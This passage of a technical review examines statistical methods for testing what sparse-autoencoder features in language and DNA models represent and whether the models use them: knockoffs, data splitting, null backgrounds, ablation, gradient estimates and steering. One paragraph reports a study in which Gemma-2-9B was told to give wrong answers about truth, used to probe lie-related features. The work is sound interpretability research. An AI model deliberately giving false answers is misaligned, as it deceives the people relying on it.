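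Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

For a feature that adds no information, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The method accepts features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

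The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative, and an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 features. Estimating the covariance of so many features was impractical, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the method set a threshold of 0.158 and accepted 129 of them. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

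The main weakness is that the knockoffs are drawn from a normal distribution. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero, so normally distributed knockoffs can match their covariances but not their full distribution, and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. Even where it does, it limits only the average share of false findings over repeated experiments, so the share among these 129 features could be higher.

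A feature can fail the test because the test lacks power or because another feature carries the same information, so Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations. The accepted features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the others' scores, but this is partly circular, because the method selects for high scores. Restricting the search to the most active features may also have excluded rare ones that track sentiment closely.

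### Choosing a concept on one text and testing it on another

These methods correct for the number of features, but researchers often choose the concept only after seeing where a feature fires. Suppose a feature has no association with any of 100 candidate concepts. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The maximum-statistic test can correct for a fixed list of 100 candidates, but not for a label that a language model writes after reading the passages that activate the feature most strongly, because nobody knows which other labels the model might have written.

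Data splitting solves this problem. The researcher chooses the concept on one part of the text and tests it on another, where the chance patterns that influenced the choice are unlikely to recur. The researcher then needs to correct only for the number of features tested. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* divides 1,200 sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for selecting features and their concepts, and 20% for testing the effects of intervening on those features. Guo and colleagues select features on 7,063 prompts and evaluate them on another 1,755.

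Robbani's results show how large the inflation can be. In one check, Robbani chose the best head using three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth. In the other, Robbani chose it using half of the groups and scored it on the other half. The best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63 for groups defined by age and political party, and from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion.

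*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that confidence intervals are also too optimistic for the component that looks best out of many, and recommends reporting Bonferroni-corrected intervals alongside the uncorrected estimates.

Splitting leaves less text for each step, so it can miss weak associations. Each document also has to stay whole within one part. If half of the document that uses "Matilda" 408 times went into each part, a feature for that name would seem to track male authors in both.

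### Why corrections can't repair a null model

Corrections for multiple testing assume that each p-value is valid. In a mailing-list reply, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, Gries (2010) defends significance tests against Kilgarriff by citing a rebuttal in which corrected p-values sometimes worked as intended. Whether they do depends on the test. When Lijffijt and colleagues compared fiction by men and women with the false discovery rate set at 5%, the bootstrap test found 74 common words that differed significantly. The chi-squared test also found significant differences for at least 53 common words that the bootstrap test rejected, including "I", which had a bootstrap p-value of 0.52.

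In the simulated binding sites of Ferkingstad and colleagues, uniform placement also left 17 to 19 false rejections per 100 tests after a correction for multiple testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related distinction between estimation errors, which standard statistical practice can address, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim.

The feature introduced at the outset, which fires on words such as "shall" and "pursuant" in an invented corpus where 3% of tokens are legal, shows such a mismatch. The mismatch would remain even if the feature's 200 firings came from 200 different documents and were independent. Against the whole corpus, the p-value for 60 legal firings would be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and multiplying it by 16,384 to correct for multiple tests would still leave it below 10⁻³⁵. Against positions with the same words, the p-value is about 0.3 before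 any correction.

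## Does beating a strong background show that the model uses the concept?

Beating even the strictest background shows only that a feature is associated with a concept, not that the model uses it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested for use by ablation and found evidence of it for 45% of strongly enriched features. How strong that evidence is depends on the details of the experiment.

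### From enrichment to removal

The study trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using Wikipedia articles. Each SAE had 6,144 or 8,192 features, 32 of which could fire on a token. A feature's "concept" was the next token whose frequency rose most when the feature fired. For example, a feature that fires on "Town" could have "send" as its concept if the text often mentions someone called Townsend. A feature passed if its enrichment exceeded four.

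In each of the four configurations, the study also scored four null features:

- a random direction in activation space
- the direction of the most enriched feature, with its coordinates shuffled
- the same direction with its coordinates in order, plus noise 0.6 times its length
- the SAE feature with the lowest firing rate above zero

All 16 failed. None scored above 1.2, while the features behind the shuffled and noisy versions scored between 137 and 187.

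The study acknowledges that these nulls were an easy test. Part of the reason may be that firing rate limits enrichment. If a unit fires on a share r of tokens, its enrichment can't exceed 1/r. An average feature in the smaller SAEs fires on about 0.5% of tokens, so its enrichment could reach 192. The first three nulls weren't this sparse, because they only measured how far activations pointed in a direction and set negative values to zero. Any null that was positive on a quarter of tokens was limited to an enrichment of 4, so it would have failed whatever it responded to. Nulls with the same firing rate as real features would have been a better test. In an earlier run, which defined concepts by the current token, one noisy copy scored 69 and passed.

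Between 605 and 1,453 features per configuration passed the enrichment test. The study took the 150 most enriched from each and removed their contributions one at a time on separate text. It then computed a specificity score:

S = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE(ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C)

Here ΔL_C is the average rise in the model's prediction error where the concept is the next token, and ΔL_¬C is the average rise everywhere else. SE is the standard error of the difference, computed across sequences. A feature counted as supported if S exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Each feature had three control features from the same layer, with similar firing rates and strengths but different concepts.

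Of the 600 selected features, 191 had concepts too rare in the separate text to test, and 4 had no suitable control. These are the results for the other 405. The last column shows how often the test detected directions that should affect the concept, which serve as positive controls:

| Model and layer | Enriched features supported | Controls supported | Positive controls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
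| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 45% | 0.5% | |

The gap between 45% and 0.5% suggests that enrichment is informative about what features do. But over half of the labels lacked support, even though they came from the most enriched features. Support was 55% among the top ten in each configuration and 45% among the top 150, so it may be lower still for features that only just passed.

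Another weakness is that nearly a fifth of the selected features had a concept that came from a single article. For these 118 features, all of them untestable, the concept was the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in that article and nowhere else in the text used for selection. If all the untestable features count as unsupported, the overall figure falls to 31%.

The study set its main measure in advance but changed several definitions after a first run. That run gave 46% for the selected features and 7% for controls, so the main result held both before and after the changes, but the controls were nearly perfect only afterward.

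### How much did the ablation test miss?

An ablation test can miss a feature that the model does use. To estimate how often this happens, the study removed the direction along which the concept token's score rises fastest, which should damage predictions of that token. In the two Pythia-160M configurations, the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. If the test also detects 90% of the enriched features that the model uses, and never supports the others, then the model uses 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%, of them. Missed features would then explain very little of the gap between 40% and 100%.

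This estimate is probably too low. The positive controls are directions chosen for their effect on the token, while a real feature may have a small effect that is harder to detect. If the test detected only 60% of such features, the true share would be 67%.

No correction is possible for Pythia-410M because the positive control failed. In layer 8, removing the supposedly important direction damaged the concept less than it damaged other tokens 93% of the time.

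The study's other test, activating features where they are normally inactive, supported 65% of them, including 100 of the 222 that the removal test had not supported. But this test had no matched controls, so it is unclear how many features would pass it by chance. It also tests whether a feature can influence the model, not whether the model normally relies on it.

### A background that keeps word pairs

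The enrichment rule compares a token's frequency after a feature fires with its frequency in the whole text. This background preserves only single-token counts, just as the shuffle in the mRNA dispute preserved only single-base counts. But the concept here is the next token, so it involves a pair of tokens.

In an invented text of 30,000 positions, "send" is the next token at 100. A feature fires on all 200 occurrences of "Town", and "send" follows 80 of them. The feature's enrichment for "send" is (80/200) / (100/30,000), or 120. Against a background that keeps word pairs, the enrichment is 1, because "send" also follows 40% of the occurrences of "Town" in that background.

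Removing this feature might well damage the prediction of "send", so it could also pass the ablation test. The model would then be using the feature to complete a common pair, and the label "predicts *send*" would be fair. A broader label such as "surnames" would still need to be tested against a background with the same words, because ablation doesn't show whether a label is too broad.

### Interventions need a background too

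The specificity score also has a weak background. Suppose that removing the "Town" feature raises the prediction error by 0.1 wherever the feature fires, whatever the next token is. It fires at 80 of the 100 positions before "send", so ΔL_C is 0.08. It fires at only 120 of the other 29,900 positions, so ΔL_¬C is about 0.0004. The feature could easily pass, even though its effect doesn't depend on whether the next token is "send". Comparing the 80 positions with the 120 others where it fires would show no difference.

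The matched controls have a similar problem. A control that fires as often as the tested feature, but independently of "send", would be active at fewer than one of the 100 positions on average. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, so a low success rate for these controls is unsurprising. A stricter control would subtract a random vector of the same size as the tested feature's contribution, at the same positions.

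Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a more informative comparison. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about whether statements were true, and studied a linear classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions matched the classifier's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

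Removing 16 features near the top of both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the classifier changed the answer on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. The classifier-only features therefore seem important when compared with random features, even though they had less effect than features on both lists.

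The gap was smaller on held-out statements, with 12.2% for features on both lists, 8.5% for classifier-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Random features were also an easy background to beat. Removing them barely changed the model's predictions, probably because most were inactive on these prompts.

### Binding or just a motif?

Researchers who study DNA models also have to distinguish a concept from a cue that accompanies it. A transcription factor tends to bind at a particular motif, but many copies of the motif have no protein attached. A feature that detects the motif will therefore seem to detect binding if the background is ordinary DNA. To test whether the feature detects binding, researchers need to compare its activations on bound and unbound copies of the motif.

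In *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, Ali (2026) trained SAEs on two DNA models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2. Matching features to known motifs without further controls produced hundreds of spurious "transcription-factor features", because GC content and repeated elements confounded the comparison. Ali then matched sequences for composition and separated binding from the presence of a motif.

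To test whether the models use the concept, Ali removed feature directions and measured how the models' predictions shifted. For each combination of three transcription factors and two models, between 7 and 14 of the 15 features tested passed. Scrambled binding labels and randomly selected features gave no detectable signal.

These are good controls, but neither rules out that the features respond to another cue that accompanies binding. Ali concludes that the models use these features to represent binding in particular cell types. But a model that reads only DNA gets the same sequence for every cell type, so the features must respond to something in the sequence around bound sites. "Sequence typical of bound sites" may be a safer label than "binding".

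Other work on genomic models supports testing features by intervention. *Hidden State Genomics* found that correlations with known regulatory regions were inconsistent across layers and insufficient for causal claims. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Causal, Lineage-Specific Context Features in Chromatin Foundation Models*, steering with selected features closed 11.2% of a prediction gap, 4.5 times as much as a random baseline. The random baseline therefore closed about 2.5% of the gap, which would have been counted as part of the features' effect if steering had been compared only with no intervention.

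### Why activations alone can't settle the question

Guo and colleagues prove that scores based on activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of an intervention. In one of their examples, two numbers in a model are equal on every natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. A model whose output depended only on the first would produce the same data, so no enrichment ratio, correlation or p-value from these data could distinguish the two models, however strict the background.

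A researcher with access to the model can compute what the data leave out. For an intervention that changes the activations H by Δ, Guo and colleagues estimate the effect on the output F as

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F(H)

The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation, so it can be used to estimate the effect of ablating a feature. This estimate was tested on four language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

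A linear model fitted to natural activations was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. It read only the last token of the prompt, so it predicted no effect for features that fired only on earlier tokens. Predictions of no effect counted as wrong, so the low score doesn't mean that the linear model was worse than guessing.

Their illustration, chosen after the main analysis, uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

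The gradient estimate is accurate only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the estimate was wrong by more than half its size in most cases. They still consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates. The null-controls results fit this view, since enriched features passed the ablation test far more often than controls.

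### Where a feature is active and what it controls

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who used a permutation test to link features to introspective answers, also steered the model with some of those features. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They added or subtracted multiples of its direction while the model answered questions about itself:

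| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

If the feature only controlled disclaimers, adding it should have kept them common. At +500, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. This is weak evidence on its own, because only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

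Subtracting a similar feature in Gemma 2 gave a clearer result. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61% of answers, as expected from the feature's label, but the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, and 89% of the answers had no heavy repetition. The label described where the feature was active but left out much of the effect of subtracting it. A search of 50 features in Qwen found no further clear cases, so nobody knows how common such incomplete labels are.

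Steering can also make a feature look more important than it is. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) examined a Gemma 2 feature that fires on unfamiliar names. Earlier researchers had steered with this feature, using a vector about twice as long as the activation itself, and made the model decline nearly all questions about unknown people and things. When Che and Li kept the feature within its natural range, the model's behaviour barely changed.

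Their tests use the natural difference between two prompts as the yardstick. Let c₁ be a question about something unknown and c₀ a matching question about something known, and let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's values on them. Y(c, z) is how often the model declines to answer c with the feature set to z, and Δ is the natural difference in that rate between the two kinds of question. Then, averaging over pairs,

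installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Installation measures how much of the natural difference the feature can produce alone, and removal measures how much of it disappears without the feature's usual value. On both measures, a score of 1 means the whole difference. Installing the unfamiliar-name feature's natural values produced only a small fraction of the difference.

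The tests can detect strong effects. In Pythia-70M, a set of 147 features for matching verbs to their subjects reproduced much of the model's behaviour on new nouns. The result depended on how Che and Li wrote the values into the model, so that method matters as much as the replacement value does in ablation.

### When another pathway hides a feature's role

Removing a feature may have no effect because another does the same job, as with GPT-2's backup heads. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two features' contributions, and both are 1. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this as one reason for preferring steering to ablation.

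*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) shows how hard such results are to interpret. It selected 300 features partly for their correlation with whether a model's answers were correct, but removing them one at a time had negligible effects. The features may be redundant, so that others compensate when one is removed, or they may accompany correct answers without contributing to them. Steering with 50 to 300 of the features together didn't improve accuracy either. That makes redundancy a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because steering with features is not the same as removing them together.

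Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that suppressing any one of three Qwen features left recipes and repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three together kept the format but replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions with a similar overall effect on the activations. Five other sets of three features produced no such answers out of 360.

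Joint suppression is also a larger push than single suppression at the same strength, so it should be compared with a background of equally large pushes. When one of the Qwen features was suppressed harder to match, 1 of 90 answers contained the codes. This is fewer than when all three were suppressed together, but the confidence intervals overlap. In Llama, suppressing one feature at a matched size did about as much damage as suppressing three, so redundancy may not be the explanation there.

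How redundant features seem also varies with the SAE. When Cho and colleagues removed features that respond to a single word, they checked whether that word stayed within about twice its previous rank among the model's predictions at the same layer. It did for 96% to 98% of features from LlamaScope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-type models. For SAEs from GemmaScope, a similar collection for Gemma models, the figure was usually 62% to 71%, with one exception at 91%. Because the two collections cover different models, the difference could come from the SAEs, the models or both.

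Che and Li's rescue test can detect some roles that removal misses. A researcher changes an earlier part of the model so that both the feature and the behaviour change, then restores only the feature. If the behaviour returns, the feature can affect it, even if a redundant feature would have compensated for its removal. But when the behaviour needs several features, removing one has an effect while restoring only one does not. Che and Li therefore measure use by the larger of the removal and rescue scores. Low scores on both tests are only limited evidence that a feature has no role, especially without a positive control to show that the tests could have detected one.
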